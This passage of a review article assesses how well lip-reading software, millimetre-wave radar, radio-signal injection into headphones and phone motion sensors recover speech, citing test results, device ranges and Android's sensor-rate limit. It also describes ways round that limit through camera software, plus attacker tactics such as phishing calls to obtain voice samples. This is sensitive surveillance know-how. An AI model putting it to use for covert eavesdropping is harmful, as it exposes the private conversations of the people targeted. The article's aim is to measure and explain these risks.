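The error rate fell by more than three-quarters in six years. More data and better networks both helped. One of the 2022 systems beat the 2019 system with less than a tenth of the labelled video. The gains from adding data alone seem to be shrinking. The 2024 system had 29 times as much labelled video as Auto-AVSR, enough to play for more than eleven years without a break, and made about a third fewer errors.

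Lip reading remains much less accurate than listening. Jain and Harte (2026), in *AVSRBench*, ran Auto-AVSR on the LRS3 clips with sound instead of pictures, and its error rate fell from 19.1% to 1.0%. They also point out that the test is only about 50 minutes long and favours the software, because the speakers are well lit and articulate clearly. TED speakers also use complete sentences, which helps a decoder that relies on context.

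### Settling the surest words first

Yeo and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean research university, published their system in May 2026. They claim its 19.4% error rate is the best among systems that use only LRS3 as labelled data. Uko's article goes further and calls it a new record, but three systems in the table have lower error rates. All three used far more labelled video.

The KAIST system addresses a weakness of decoding sentences from left to right. If the first word is hard to see, an ordinary decoder has to choose it before reaching easier words that would have helped identify it. In one clip, a speaker said that science fiction "is one of the greatest and most effective forms of political writing". When decoding from left to right, the software transcribed "science fiction" as "sage vision" and never corrected it, though it got the rest of the sentence right.

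The researchers instead used a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in any order. At each step, it estimates a word or piece of a word for every blank, along with a confidence. It keeps the estimates that pass a confidence threshold, or the one with the highest confidence if none pass, and then re-estimates the remaining blanks using the kept text as context. In the same clip, it filled in "and" first, then everything from "is" to "writing". With that context, it filled in "fiction", and finally "science".

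This method has to know how many blanks to start with. Too many invite extra words, and too few cut the sentence short. The researchers therefore trained a small network to estimate the length of the transcript from the video, since longer clips usually contain more words. The system tries several lengths close to the estimate and gives each resulting sentence a score:

score = sum of log(confidence of each word) + λ × log P(length given video) − β × number of steps.

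A sentence scores well if the system predicted its words with high confidence, if its length fits the video, and if the system filled the blanks in few steps. The weights λ and β set how much the length estimate and the number of steps count toward the score. The system outputs the highest-scoring sentence.

The researchers also measured how much each change helped, starting from a comparable system with a left-to-right language model and the AV-HuBERT encoder, which had an error rate of 24.9%. Switching to a diffusion model that still wrote from left to right lowered the rate to 24.3%. Letting the model choose the words it was surest of first lowered it to 23.1%, and trying several lengths lowered it to 21.9%. A newer encoder trained on more video lowered it to 19.4%. Of the total drop of 5.5 percentage points, 2.5 came from the newer encoder and 1.2 from changing the order in which words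 are chosen, the most novel part of the system.

The system still makes mistakes when two fluent wordings look alike. It transcribed "harvest contaminated tobacco" as "harvested contaminated tobacco" and, in another clip, "remember" as "remembered".

### What happens on less familiar footage

WildVSR is a test set built the same way as LRS3, but from YouTube videos with more varied speakers, recording conditions and picture quality. On its 2,854 clips, the KAIST system's error rate is 39.9%, about twice its rate on TED talks. The system was not trained on WildVSR, so this result is a better guide than the LRS3 result to how well it would work on a stranger's video.

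The system's confidence scores can help identify likely mistakes. Clips with lower average confidence tended to have more errors, with a correlation of −0.81 on WildVSR. The error rate was 87.6% in the 5.5% of clips where average confidence was below 0.5.

Other systems lose accuracy in the same way. *From Hype to Insight* (Jain and Harte, 2025) collects earlier results, in which AV-HuBERT's error rate rose from 28.6% on LRS3 to 51.7% on WildVSR. A later system, VSP-LLM, added a large language model to the AV-HuBERT encoder, which reduced the error rate to 25.4% on LRS3's TED talks but only to 51.6% on WildVSR's unfamiliar footage. Auto-AVSR had an error rate of 38.6% on WildVSR, slightly lower than that of the KAIST system a few years later.

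Jain and Harte tested whether large language models help software to read lips or only to choose words. They kept the same type of encoder and changed the decoder. Four language models of similar size, from different developers, had error rates between 25.7% and 27.2% on LRS3. In another comparison, they froze the encoder so that training could not change how it processed the video. The version with a large language model had an error rate of 28.5%, against 28.7% for a conventional decoder. Both versions scored 22.7% on a measure that counts a substituted word as an error only if it changes the meaning.

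Jain and Harte conclude that language models improve the choice of words more than the handling of the video, and that further progress depends on better encoders. More varied training video also helped. Adding BBC programmes to the TED talks used to train the conventional system cut its error rate on WildVSR from 51.7% to 47.9%. Training a 13-billion-parameter language model on TED talks alone cut the rate less, to 49.8%.

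The KAIST results support only part of this conclusion. With the AV-HuBERT encoder, the new decoding method had an error rate of 46.1% on WildVSR, 5.5 points lower than VSP-LLM. A decoder that uses context in a better order can therefore noticeably reduce errors on unfamiliar video. But replacing the encoder lowered the rate by another 6.2 points, so how the system processed the video mattered at least as much.

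### Software against human lip readers

People have claimed for at least ten years that software reads lips better than humans do. The *Lipreading Gap* study makes a more careful but narrow comparison. It uses 2,189 silent clips of single words, which 410 native English speakers had tried to identify in earlier experiments. At least ten people attempted each word.

People had an average word error rate of 83%, and the best software, a version of Auto-AVSR, had 65%. The other three systems had higher error rates than people: 96% for AV-HuBERT, 111% for a version of Auto-AVSR with less training data, and 198% for VSP-LLM, which often produced several words where the speaker had said one. None of the ten people shown "gondola" recognised it. Their guesses included "hotel" and "horseplay", while VSP-LLM produced "you are not alone".

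These results do not show whether software can beat a skilled lip reader. The participants were native speakers with no sign of training in lip reading, and a deaf person who reads lips every day might do much better. The test also used single words, which deprived people of context and put the software at a disadvantage because its developers had trained it on sentences.

To study how lip-reading software succeeds, Jain and Harte built a simple program that received no video. It was given the first three sounds of each word and picked the most likely word that began with them, based on a collection of TED transcripts. It got 41% of the words right, compared with 17% for people and 35% for the best lip-reading software. They take this as evidence that knowledge of language can account for much of the software's accuracy.

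However, the comparison favors the program, because it received three correct sounds, which a lip reader never does. In a short word such as "cat", those three sounds are the whole word. When the program received only two sounds, its score fell to 11%. The result shows that a program may need little evidence to complete a long word, but it doesn't show that lip-reading software ignores the lips.

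The software's errors correlated more strongly with how rare a word was in its training data (average strength 0.35) than with how hard people found the word to lip-read (0.22). Neither factor explains most of the errors, but software used for eavesdropping may still fail on an unusual surname or a technical term even when the speaker's lips are easy to read.

The best software also did well on visemes that people found hard. It correctly identified the one containing k and g 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. It might detect small movements of the jaw or cheeks that people miss, or it might fill in the sounds from what it has learned about words. Jain and Harte favour the second explanation, but their scores can't be used to tell which is right. The researchers worked out the visemes from the software's written answers, so whenever it guessed a whole word correctly, it got credit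 for every viseme in that word.

### Head angle, clear speakers and video calls

A person who doesn't know about a camera has no reason to face it, but moderate turns of the head seem to reduce accuracy only a little. Teng, Zhang and Saitoh (2026), in *Pose Adaptive Dynamic FiLM Modulation for Visual Speech Recognition*, built a system that estimates the head's angle and adjusts its analysis of the mouth accordingly. Its error rate on LRS3, measured in individual speech sounds rather than words, was 23.2% when the head was turned less than 15 degrees from the camera and 25.4% at 30 degrees or more. On LRS2, a similar test set from BBC television, the rate rose more steeply, from 14.0% to 19.4%.

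The group at 30 degrees or more mixes slight turns with large ones, so it could hide a sharp drop in accuracy at the largest angles. Jain and Harte's *AVSRBench* tests, from September 2026, suggest that it does. Jain and Harte ran three existing systems on six collections of video, two of which show speakers from more than one angle. The table gives word error rates from video alone, except in the last column, which gives Auto-AVSR's rates from sound alone.

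| Footage | Auto-AVSR | AV-HuBERT | Llama-AVSR | Auto-AVSR, sound only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks (LRS3) | 19.1% | 28.7% | 26.2% | 1.0% |
| Professional lipspeakers, from the front | 25.9% | 38.7% | 43.9% | 4.1% |
| Professional lipspeakers, at 30 degrees | 26.5% | 38.8% | 45.5% | 4.2% |
| Volunteers reading aloud, from the front | 45.6% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 6.6% |
| Volunteers reading aloud, at 30 degrees | 47.7% | 65.2% | 90.8% | 6.5% |
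| Short commands, exaggerated speech, from the front | 64.9% | 87.1% | 111.0% | 14.0% |
| Short commands, exaggerated speech, in profile | 92.5% | 102.5% | 180.6% | 14.0% |
| Zoom conversations | 110.1% | 92.5% | 311.5% | 25.4% |

Turning the camera by 30 degrees added less than 3 percentage points to any system's error rate. In full profile, even Auto-AVSR recovered almost nothing, though the speakers were exaggerating their lip movements. (They were listening to loud noise through headphones, which makes people speak more emphatically.)

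The speaker mattered much more than a moderate change of angle. Lipspeakers are professionals who mouth words clearly for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Auto-AVSR made far fewer errors on them than on volunteers, and a gap of 17 points remained when Jain and Harte compared the lipspeakers only with women reading the same sentences. There were only three lipspeakers, all women, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but all three systems made far more errors on the volunteers.

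The short commands show how much the systems depend on familiar wording. Each has six words in a fixed pattern, such as "place blue in b 7 please", which AV-HuBERT transcribed as "but it's blue and pizzaval bees". A system restricted to the short list of possible words would probably do far better. Without the list, a letter or digit is hard to recover because the rest of the sentence doesn't help predict it. An eavesdropper trying to lip-read a booking code or an account number would have the same problem.

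The Zoom recordings are the test most like a conversation someone might want to overhear. They come from 30 online tutorials with 118 participants. People looked away from the camera, broke off sentences and changed the subject, and many of their turns were a single word such as "yeah". Llama-AVSR, which uses a large language model, sometimes transcribed these short turns as long strings of unrelated text.

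Short turns explain at most part of the failure. When Jain and Harte kept only clips of two seconds or longer, which averaged about 16 words, Auto-AVSR still had an error rate of 105.4% and AV-HuBERT 89.7%. More training on the same kind of video also helped little. A version of Auto-AVSR with half the training data had an error rate of 113.2% on the full set of Zoom clips, compared with 110.1% in the table. Jain and Harte think progress will probably need training video of real conversations, or new ways of learning from the picture. They did not test the KAIST system, which might do better on such footage.

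Lip reading adds little when the sound is also available. Adding video to clear audio raised Auto-AVSR's error rate on volunteers reading aloud and lowered it only slightly on the exaggerated commands. Lip reading is therefore most useful to an eavesdropper who has video but no sound.

### The claim about street cameras

A September 2026 article on the technology site Gadget Review seems to contradict these results. In *Flock Cameras Can Read Your Lips Under The Right Conditions*, Barrientos (2026) states that AI tools can reconstruct words from silent street footage at "roughly 80% accuracy under the right conditions". Flock is an American company that sells surveillance cameras.

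A search found neither the original test nor any details of the footage, the distance between camera and speaker, the number of people or clips, or the scoring method. Without this information, the figure is not evidence that street cameras can be used to follow conversations.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without the missing details. If the software got 80% of words right in unrestricted conversation, it matched the KAIST system's accuracy on TED talks, with about half the error rate that system has on WildVSR. That would be remarkable for a street camera. The figure would be much less surprising if the software chose from a short list of phrases, or if the speaker stood close to the camera and spoke clearly.

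The number also resembles an older one from press coverage in 2016 of research at the University of East Anglia, which reported 80% accuracy with a single speaker and 60% with several. The coverage listed low frame rates and lips that appear small in the footage as obstacles to lip reading from CCTV. There is no evidence that the newer claim comes from that research.

Street footage adds difficulties that the published tests barely cover. The *AVSRBench* tests did not vary the distance to the speaker, so they don't show how small a mouth can be in the picture before the software fails. A camera on a pole also films people from above, but Teng and colleagues measured only sideways turns of the head and left up-and-down tilt to future work. A convincing test would use footage of unscripted conversation from a typical street camera, at known distances, and report the word error rate for every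 clip.

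## Can radar and radio signals recover speech through walls?

A radar outside a room can pick up speech through glass, wood and plasterboard, but it is unclear how many words of an ordinary conversation it could recover. Researchers testing through walls have mainly measured recognition of single spoken digits or sound quality. The November 2025 system in *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!* had a word error rate of 34.2%, but on speech played through a loudspeaker with no wall in the way. Another method, published in 2026, sends a radio signal into headphones and analyzes the signal that leaks back. It works through concrete, though mostly at short range.

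A radar can target the device playing the sound, an object near the talker, or the talker. A loudspeaker is usually the easiest target because it vibrates strongly. An object near the talker, such as a paper bag, moves much less because only sound in the air pushes it. *Who Speaks What from Afar* cites earlier work that aimed radar at the talker's throat, but most of the research below concerns devices and objects.

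### How an echo reveals a tiny movement

Millimetre-wave radar sends radio waves a few millimetres long and measures their echoes. Carmakers and factories already use such sensors. The radar transmits short bursts called chirps, which rise steadily in frequency. By the time an echo returns, the radar is sending a higher frequency, and the gap between the two frequencies gives the distance to the object. Software can therefore separate the echo of a paper bag from that of the wall behind it.

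This measures distance only to within about 4 centimetres, while speech moves objects by micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). To detect such small movements, the software follows the phase of one object's echo from chirp to chirp. If the surface moves a distance d along the beam, and the radio wave has wavelength λ, the phase changes by

4π × d ÷ λ.

The factor is 4π rather than 2π because the wave travels the extra distance twice, out and back. At a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, a movement of one micrometre shifts the phase by about a fifth of a degree. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *Privacy Leakage via Speech-induced Vibrations on Room Objects through Remote Sensing* (2023), calculate that their radar can detect movements of about 0.6 micrometres. Their formula leaves out the return journey, and including it would halve that figure to about 0.3 micrometres.

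Each chirp provides one measurement, and these radars send chirps fast enough to capture speech, but objects respond weakly to high frequencies. The November 2025 paper models a vibrating surface as a weight on a spring:

size of movement = F ÷ √((k − mω²)² + (cω)²),

where F is the force of the sound, k the stiffness of the surface, m its mass, c its damping and ω the frequency multiplied by 2π. At high frequencies the term mω² outweighs the others, so doubling the frequency cuts the movement to about a quarter.

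Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *VibSpeech*, aimed a radar at a loudspeaker and found that its vibration weakened at higher frequencies. Compared with its strongest response, the vibration was 20 decibels weaker at 500 Hz, 32 at 1,000 Hz and 44 at 2,000 Hz, so the movement shrank fourfold with each doubling of frequency. In their through-glass recordings, little above 500 Hz stood out from the noise, which leaves too little for a listener to understand the speech.

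### Why some walls let the signal through

Soundproofing stops sound, which travels as movement in air and solid materials. Radar waves are electromagnetic and can pass through many non-metallic materials without moving them, so a room can be silent from outside and still be open to radar. (Metal reflects the waves, which is why metal shielding can block them.)

A wall weakens the signal twice, once as the wave passes through and again as its echo returns. The type of wall matters as well as its thickness. Shi and colleagues got better results through 33 centimetres of wooden boards than through glass. They suggest that the smooth, flat glass reflected most of the signal before it reached the object.

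Wang and colleagues placed a radar 3 metres from a loudspeaker and tested it through soundproof glass, thin wood, sponge, a curtain and 2 centimetres of plasterboard. Sound quality varied, but by their measures the speech remained intelligible through every material. The November 2025 system was tested through glass, acrylic and cardboard, and its developers warn that heavy or absorbent walls may stop it from working. None of these tests used brick or concrete, so "through walls" in a paper's title or summary may mean through a window or a thin partition.

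### Phones and headphones

The earpiece of a phone shakes the whole phone slightly during a call. In 2022, researchers at Penn State used this vibration in mmSpy to recover the voice of the person at the other end. *"Eavesdropping" Side-channel Attack Can Spy Through Phone Vibrations* (Hertz, 2022) reports a movement of about 7 micrometres and 83% accuracy from one foot away, falling to 43% at six feet. The method worked even when people and microphones nearby could not pick up the call. The researchers acknowledged that its short range may make it seem impractical.

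According to the November 2025 paper, the system recognised only digits, although Hertz describes the 83% as accuracy in detecting speech, which sounds like transcription. At six feet, the system got more than half of the digits wrong but still did much better than guessing.

A second 2022 system, mmEve, used the Harvard sentences, a standard test set, instead of digits. Its developers scored the strength of the recovered signal rather than the words. The November 2025 paper lists both systems as unable to work through walls and notes that neither team tested speakers outside the training data. Wang and colleagues add that both systems recover only a narrow band of frequencies, which makes the speech harder to understand.

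Headphones are a harder target because their structure absorbs most of the vibration before it reaches the outside. Xu, Chen and colleagues tested five pairs of headphones and two pairs of earphones in *mmEar* (2024). The movement was too faint for the usual way of separating a vibrating object's echo from those of still objects nearby, so they developed a correction that works with a weaker signal. One network then removed noise and another restored lost detail. They trained the second network on 64,000 simulated recordings and then on 640 real ones.

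Most tests used a model head in clear view of the radar, 20 centimetres to 2 metres away. At 50 centimetres, all five headphones scored above 0.71 on the same 0-to-1 intelligibility scale as the crisp-packet videos, and both earphones scored above 0.64. When a person wore the headphones while sitting or standing, the score was about 0.66. Quality dropped sharply when the volume was below 40% of maximum.

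Six volunteers rated the intelligibility of 60 recovered sentences. When the headphone wearer was seated or standing, they gave about 7.2 out of 10, compared with less than 2 before the networks cleaned up the sound. The volunteers did not write down what they heard, so the ratings do not measure how many words they would have got right. Xu and colleagues assume that an eavesdropper need not know the headphone model in advance, but they describe no test in which the final round of training excluded the headphone model under attack.

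### Objects in the room

Shi and colleagues tested objects that might be near a loudspeaker or a person. They played recordings of people saying single digits, at about 70 decibels, half a metre from each object. Their software scanned the echoes for the object that responded most strongly to speech, and several antennas together focused the beam on that object.

The table gives the share of digits the system recognised. "Labelled" means the network had trained on radar readings of the target's voice, paired with the correct digits. Shi and colleagues suggest an eavesdropper could get such readings by replaying recordings from a public webinar beside a similar object. "Unlabelled" means the network learned the digits from other people's voices, then adapted to the target's voice using radar readings without the correct digits.

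| Object | 0.5 m, labelled | 0.5 m, unlabelled | 5 m, labelled | 5 m, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper bag | 95.4% | 76.1% | 93.2% | 74.2% |
| Plastic storage bin | 95.2% | 69.1% | 94.1% | 67.3% |
| Cardboard box | 93.6% | 67.3% | 92.1% | 63.6% |
| Tinfoil | 93.2% | 77.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Printer | 64.5% | 45.9% | no speech detected | no speech detected |

The distances are from the radar to the object. Moving the radar ten times further away made surprisingly little difference to accuracy, except for the printer. Not having labelled readings of the target's voice lowered accuracy much more, by between 16 and 28 percentage points. The researchers detected speech patterns at up to 11 metres, but they did not measure digit recognition accuracy at that distance.

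The wall tests used a more favourable arrangement, with the radar 10 centimetres from one side of the wall and a sheet of tinfoil 20 centimetres from the other. Through the wooden wall, the system recognised about 93% of digits with labelled training and 70% without. Through glass, it recognised about 80% with labelled training and 53% without. (The paper's abstract gives the lowest through-wall score without labels as 58%, rather than the 53% in its text.) Since the 5-metre tests had no wall, the study does not show that the system could work through a wall from across a room.

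### Filling in the missing frequencies

Recognising open-vocabulary speech requires more of the frequencies that objects lose when sound makes them vibrate. VibSpeech uses a two- to four-second sample of the target's voice to estimate these frequencies. Wang and colleagues suggest that an eavesdropper could record the sample with a hidden microphone or a phishing call.

The system first uses one network to turn the voice sample into a list of numbers that describes how the person's mouth and throat shape sound. Software then cleans the radar signal, keeping the pitch of the voice and its harmonics and suppressing the noise between them. A second network combines the cleaned signal with the voice description to estimate frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, and a third turns the result into audio. The researchers trained the second network on ordinary recordings with everything above 500 Hz removed,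 so it needed no radar readings of the target.

In the main test, the radar was 3 metres from a loudspeaker, behind two layers of soundproof glass. The loudspeaker played audiobook sentences by 40 people at 68 decibels. Wang and colleagues measured distortion, meaning how much the tone of the recovered speech differed from the original, and they treat scores below 8 as satisfactory. The raw signal scored 11.5 and the finished speech 3.9. Without a voice sample, the finished speech scored 9.7.

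The voice sample has to come from the person whose speech is being recovered. In one comparison, distortion was 3.3 with a sample of the man's own voice, 9.1 with another man's and 10.2 with a woman's. The method also needs a wide enough range of low frequencies. When the researchers kept only vibrations below 200 Hz, distortion rose above 11.

A voice sample can show how someone pronounces an s, but the network has to infer from the low frequencies whether they have just said one. A distortion score is a poor measure of how often that inference is wrong.

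The November 2025 system, mmSpeech, shows how far sound quality and word accuracy can differ. It relies on a light, reflective plastic film, like that of a snack packet, which its developers assume is already in the room, and it does not need a voice sample. The film was half a metre from a loudspeaker playing audiobook sentences at 75 decibels, and 1.5 metres from the radar. The networks trained first on clean speech with artificial noise that imitated a radar signal, then on real radar recordings.

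Distortion was 5.2, well below 8, and 20 volunteers rated the speech quality 4.14 out of 5, but an ordinary speech recogniser got most of the words wrong.

| Speech given to the recogniser | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Original recordings | 7.2% |
| Raw radar signal | 86.8% |
| Speech recovered by mmSpeech | 69.9% |
| Recovered speech, with a recogniser retrained on such speech | 34.2% |

The researchers attribute the 69.9% to small acoustic differences that cause software errors but do not change the meaning. The improvement after retraining partly supports this explanation. But the volunteers rated quality rather than transcribing the speech, so the test does not show how many words a person would have understood.

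The 34.2% also comes from speakers whose voices were in the training data, although the sentences were new. For seven speakers outside the training data, distortion rose only to 5.9, which suggests that the system can work on new voices, but the paper gives no word error rate for these speakers or for the barrier tests. In the barrier tests, intelligibility on the 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.80 with a clear view to 0.76 through cardboard, 0.69 through glass and 0.64 through acrylic. The system worked at distances of up to 4.5 metres, but quality fell badly when the radar was 45 degrees to one side or when the sound dropped to 55 decibels.

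### Working out who is speaking

A meeting transcript is less useful to an eavesdropper if it doesn't show who said what. The December 2025 study *Who Speaks What from Afar* separated speakers by measuring the vibrations of several objects at once. A person's voice shakes a nearby paper bag more than a calendar at the far end of the table, and the nearer object also keeps more of the high frequencies, so each seat produces its own pattern across the objects. Software estimates the number of patterns and groups the speech by pattern, without needing voice samples from the people in the room.

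The method tells speakers apart more by where they sit than by how their voices sound. In most of the tests, the "speakers" were a single loudspeaker that the researchers moved between positions. In one comparison, patterns from the same position had a similarity of 0.98 even when the digits differed, while patterns from two different positions had a similarity of 0.61 for the same digits. The system could therefore confuse two people who swapped seats during a meeting.

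The radar was outside a soundproof room, behind a double-pane window, and three sheets of tinfoil lay on a table inside. In the best arrangements, the system assigned speech to the right position 99% of the time. Accuracy stayed above 90% with four positions close together, and with the objects 2.8 metres from the radar. With two paper bags and a cardboard box instead of tinfoil, accuracy was 95% for five positions.

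The researchers ran a separate, easier test of word recovery. A network recognised 85% of digits played through the loudspeaker, but the researchers mention no window between the radar and the objects in that test. They did not attempt whole sentences. Combining signals from several objects made the speech clearer, but the benefit almost disappeared for some objects beyond 2.5 metres.

### Tests with live talkers

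Three of these radar studies included people speaking in person. In one, Shi and colleagues asked ten people to speak digits 20 centimetres from a sheet of tinfoil, with the radar half a metre from the foil and no wall. The system recognised 87.2% of the digits with labelled training data and 49.8% without. With loudspeaker speech and the same foil, those figures were 93.2% and 77.3%. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy for live speech partly to quieter voices and a smaller training set.

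Wang and colleagues tested one man, who read aloud at about 72 decibels, 40 centimetres from tinfoil, while the radar measured the foil from 3 metres away through soundproof glass. The distortion score was 7.3, just inside their limit of 8 and much worse than the 3.9 average for loudspeakers. This is the closest of the three to eavesdropping on a real conversation through a barrier, but it involved only one person, and the paper's main results do not include the number of words recovered.

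In the December 2025 study, three volunteers sat around a table with three sheets of tinfoil and said digits. The system told the speakers apart 99% of the time. The researchers also measured how clear the recovered speech was, but did not score whether the system recognised the digits.

In all three tests, tinfoil picked up the voice. Shi and colleagues' results with paper bags suggest that more ordinary objects could work too, but the sound in those tests came from a loudspeaker.

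### Sending a signal into the device

*Injected and Leaked* (Yan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes InjectEave, an attack that does not depend on vibration. The electrical signal that drives a headphone changes too slowly to spread far as a radio wave. InjectEave sends a steady radio signal at the device, and components such as amplifiers mix the audio into it. Some of the mixed signal leaks back out, and a neural network reduces the distortion. On one pair of headphones at 50 centimetres, this raised the intelligibility score from 0.58 to 0.72.

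The paper's headline range is 30 metres, but most devices leaked over much shorter distances. The table gives the furthest distance at which Yan and colleagues detected a steady test tone in at least 5 of 30 attempts.

| Device | Range for a test tone |
|---|---|
| UGreen wireless headphones | 6 m |
| Philips wireless headphones | 6 m |
| HP wireless headphones | 4 m |
| Sony wired headphones on a Dell computer | 5 m |
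| Sony wired headphones on a MacBook | 4 m |
| Apple wired earphones on an iPhone | 1 m |
| Flyingvoice desk phone | 3 m |

Detecting a tone is much easier than recovering words. With the UGreen headphones, word accuracy (100% minus the word error rate) was 93.7% at 50 centimetres but only 4.4% at 5 metres, even though 5 metres is within the range in the table. Accuracy at 50 centimetres fell to 50.5% when the receiving antenna was at an unfavourable angle. A better receiver extended the effective range for these headphones to just over 8 metres.

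To reach 30 metres, the researchers used an amplifier to make the transmitted signal much stronger. They tested this only on the UGreen and Philips headphones, and reported recovering "audible speech information" without giving a word error rate. The result therefore shows that some speech can leak that far from two products, but not how much of it an eavesdropper could understand.

The evidence that InjectEave works through walls is stronger. It uses much longer radio waves than the radars do, and longer waves generally pass through concrete more easily. In the laboratory, a concrete barrier reduced word accuracy for the headphones by only about 3%. Yan and colleagues then tried the attack through a 30-centimetre solid concrete wall in a hotel and a meeting room, a little over a metre from the headphones. The headphones played computer-generated conversations, and one recovered sentence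 included the time and address of a meeting. In a test of playback volume, the word error rate was about 22% at 65 decibels, a typical level for a business call.

As with mmSpy and mmEar, the main victim is the person at the other end of the call. A microphone produces a far weaker electrical signal than a headphone receives, so the wearer's voice is harder to capture. Yan and colleagues recovered intelligible audio from two separate microphones, but only within about 30 centimetres and at the microphones' most sensitive setting.

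InjectEave needs no recording of the victim's voice, because its network trained entirely on simulated signals. But the eavesdropper has to know which model of device the victim uses and test a similar one beforehand. One test is enough for several units of the same product, because what the researchers learned from one pair of UGreen headphones worked on two other pairs without adjustment. The Sony headphones responded differently when the researchers moved them from the Dell to the MacBook, so an eavesdropper targeting wired headphones would also need to know what they are plugged into.

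## Can the sensors in a phone or computer mouse pick up speech?

A phone's motion sensors can pick up speech that the phone plays through its own loudspeaker. In a November 2026 test on six phones at full volume, software recovered about half the words. The sensors pick up much less from the quiet earpiece, and almost nothing from someone talking nearby. Researchers have also recovered recorded speech with the optical sensor in a computer mouse and the laser in a robot vacuum cleaner.

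These methods use a sensor already in the room, so an eavesdropper only has to get software onto a device that can read it, rather than place a radar or telescope near the victim.

### How a loudspeaker shakes the sensors

In a phone's loudspeaker, an electric current pushes a small coil back and forth in a magnetic field, and the coil drives a diaphragm that moves the air. The moving parts also push back on the phone, and the resulting vibration spreads through the case and circuit board to the motion sensors, which usually sit on the same board.

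An accelerometer contains a tiny weight on springs. When the phone jerks, the weight lags behind, and the sensor works out the acceleration from how far the weight has shifted:

acceleration ≈ k × x ÷ m,

where x is the shift, k the stiffness of the springs and m the mass of the weight. The weight in a gyroscope vibrates all the time. If the phone turns at a rate ω while the weight moves at speed v, the weight feels a sideways force of

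F = 2 × m × v × ω,

and the sensor works out the rotation from the sideways movement that results. Sound can also push the weight sideways, and the gyroscope then registers a rotation that never happened.

Ji and colleagues, who ran the November 2026 test, treat nearby speech and sound from earphones as too weak to matter, because most of the energy in airborne sound never enters the solid case.

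### From digits to sentences

In the first well-known test, *Gyrophone*, Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly (2014) played recordings of spoken digits at about 75 decibels through separate loudspeakers, including a subwoofer, and read a nearby phone's gyroscope 200 times a second. The vocabulary had eleven words, because it included both "oh" and "zero", so guessing would be right 9% of the time.

A general-purpose speech recogniser, retrained on the gyroscope readings, recognised 14% of digits. The researchers did better by comparing each reading with stored examples, stretching or squeezing them in time to find the best match. This method recognised 65% for one speaker whose voice the software had already learned. For a mixed group of ten speakers it recognised 17%, and on a second phone it did no better than guessing. Combining the readings of two phones, which measured at slightly different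 moments, raised the score for the known speaker to 77%.

Michalevsky and colleagues warned that such software could expose credit card numbers. But if the 65% score applies to each digit and the errors are independent, the software would get all sixteen digits right only about once in a thousand attempts.

Later researchers used the accelerometer to pick up speech from the phone's own loudspeaker. *Motion Sensor-based Privacy Attack on Smartphones* (2019) describes Spearphone, an attack on calls in speakerphone mode. According to a later paper, it recognised about 80% of digits. Spearphone's developers also tested the earpiece, the small speaker held to the ear, but a call at full volume on their LG phone left no visible trace of speech in the accelerometer readings.

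Mahdad, Zhao and colleagues (2022) returned to the earpiece in *EarSpy* because some newer phones have a larger speaker there, which also serves as one of the phone's two stereo speakers. They chose two OnePlus phones whose earpieces were louder than those of the other phones they measured, though still only 40 to 46 decibels. People sat holding the phones while recordings played. The best accuracy in identifying spoken digits was 56.4% on one phone and 41.6% on the other, compared with 10% for guessing.

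Those percentages count only the digits that the software detected. On the better phone, it detected 788 of the 1,500 digits played and correctly recognised only about 30% of all the digits played. On the other phone, it recognised about 17%. The test also used only three speakers, whose voices appeared in both the training and test data. Bruce Schneier wrote in *Recovering Smartphone Voice from the Accelerometer* (2022), "It's not great, but it's an impressive start."

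Some of EarSpy's accuracy may not come from speech. Mahdad and colleagues played all the recordings in one category before starting the next, so a slow change in the readings, such as one caused by a loosening grip, would line up with the categories. They also found that filtering out everything below 1 Hz removed the information they needed, although a voice makes no sound that low. Aliasing could shift only a small part of a voice below 1 Hz. When they held the phone in a clamp, the software still identified the speaker's gender 97.3% of the time. This makes hand movement an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a slow drift in the sensor, and they did not report the same check for digit recognition.

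Systems moved to open vocabulary at about the same time. *From Profiling to Parameterization* (Ji, Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists the main systems by what they produce. Spearphone and its 2020 successor AccelEve chose from a fixed list of words. In 2022 AccEar rebuilt audio of unrestricted speech for people to listen to, and in 2023 ISpyU turned accelerometer and gyroscope readings directly into written sentences. ISpyU needed many hours of recordings from the same model of phone as the victim's.

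### Android's limit on motion sensors

Gyrophone proposed a simple defence, limiting how often apps can read the sensors. Phones already did this in 2014, but only to save power. Android's limit was 200 measurements a second, and Apple's was 100. By 2022, the two phones tested in EarSpy delivered 420 and 520 measurements a second.

Android 12, released in 2021, brought back a default limit of 200 measurements a second for the gyroscope and the accelerometer. To exceed it, an app must declare a special permission. Android does not ask the user to approve this permission, but declaring it can lead to closer scrutiny when the developer submits the app to Google's store. Ji and colleagues cite a study of apps that had used the fastest rate on Android 10, which found that fewer than 4% of them declared the permission on Android 12. The limit applies only to apps written for Android 12 or later,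 which may explain why one of the EarSpy phones delivered 520 measurements a second while running Android 12.

Android 12 also introduced two privacy switches that affect every app. Turning off the microphone switch silences the microphone and limits the motion sensors to 200 measurements a second, even for apps with the special permission. Turning off the camera switch sends apps blank pictures.

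The limit works well against transcription. Ji and colleagues' word accuracy at that rate was only 2.3%, even after they retrained the software for it. The limit protects simpler information less well. Gyrophone recognised some digits at that rate, and EarSpy still identified gender 91% of the time, though the doubts about its method apply here too.

If a phone enforces the limit by discarding readings, aliasing folds the higher frequencies of the voice into the remaining readings, so Ji and colleagues recommend filtering those frequencies out first. In July 2026 they also reported a flaw in how Android shares a sensor between apps. When one app asks for fast readings, another app that Android should limit to 200 a second may receive the fast readings too. Google acknowledged the problem.

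### Getting round the limit through the camera

Android's limit on the usual way apps read the gyroscope does not apply to the camera software. That software uses the gyroscope to correct for shaky hands and, on many phones, passes the readings to whichever app is using the camera.

In their November study, Ji and colleagues checked 50 Android phones released between 2020 and 2026.

| Gyroscope readings a second available through the camera | Number of phones |
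|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| About 30 | 8 |
| 90–100 | 3 |
| 400–500 | 20 |
| 800–1,000 | 6 |

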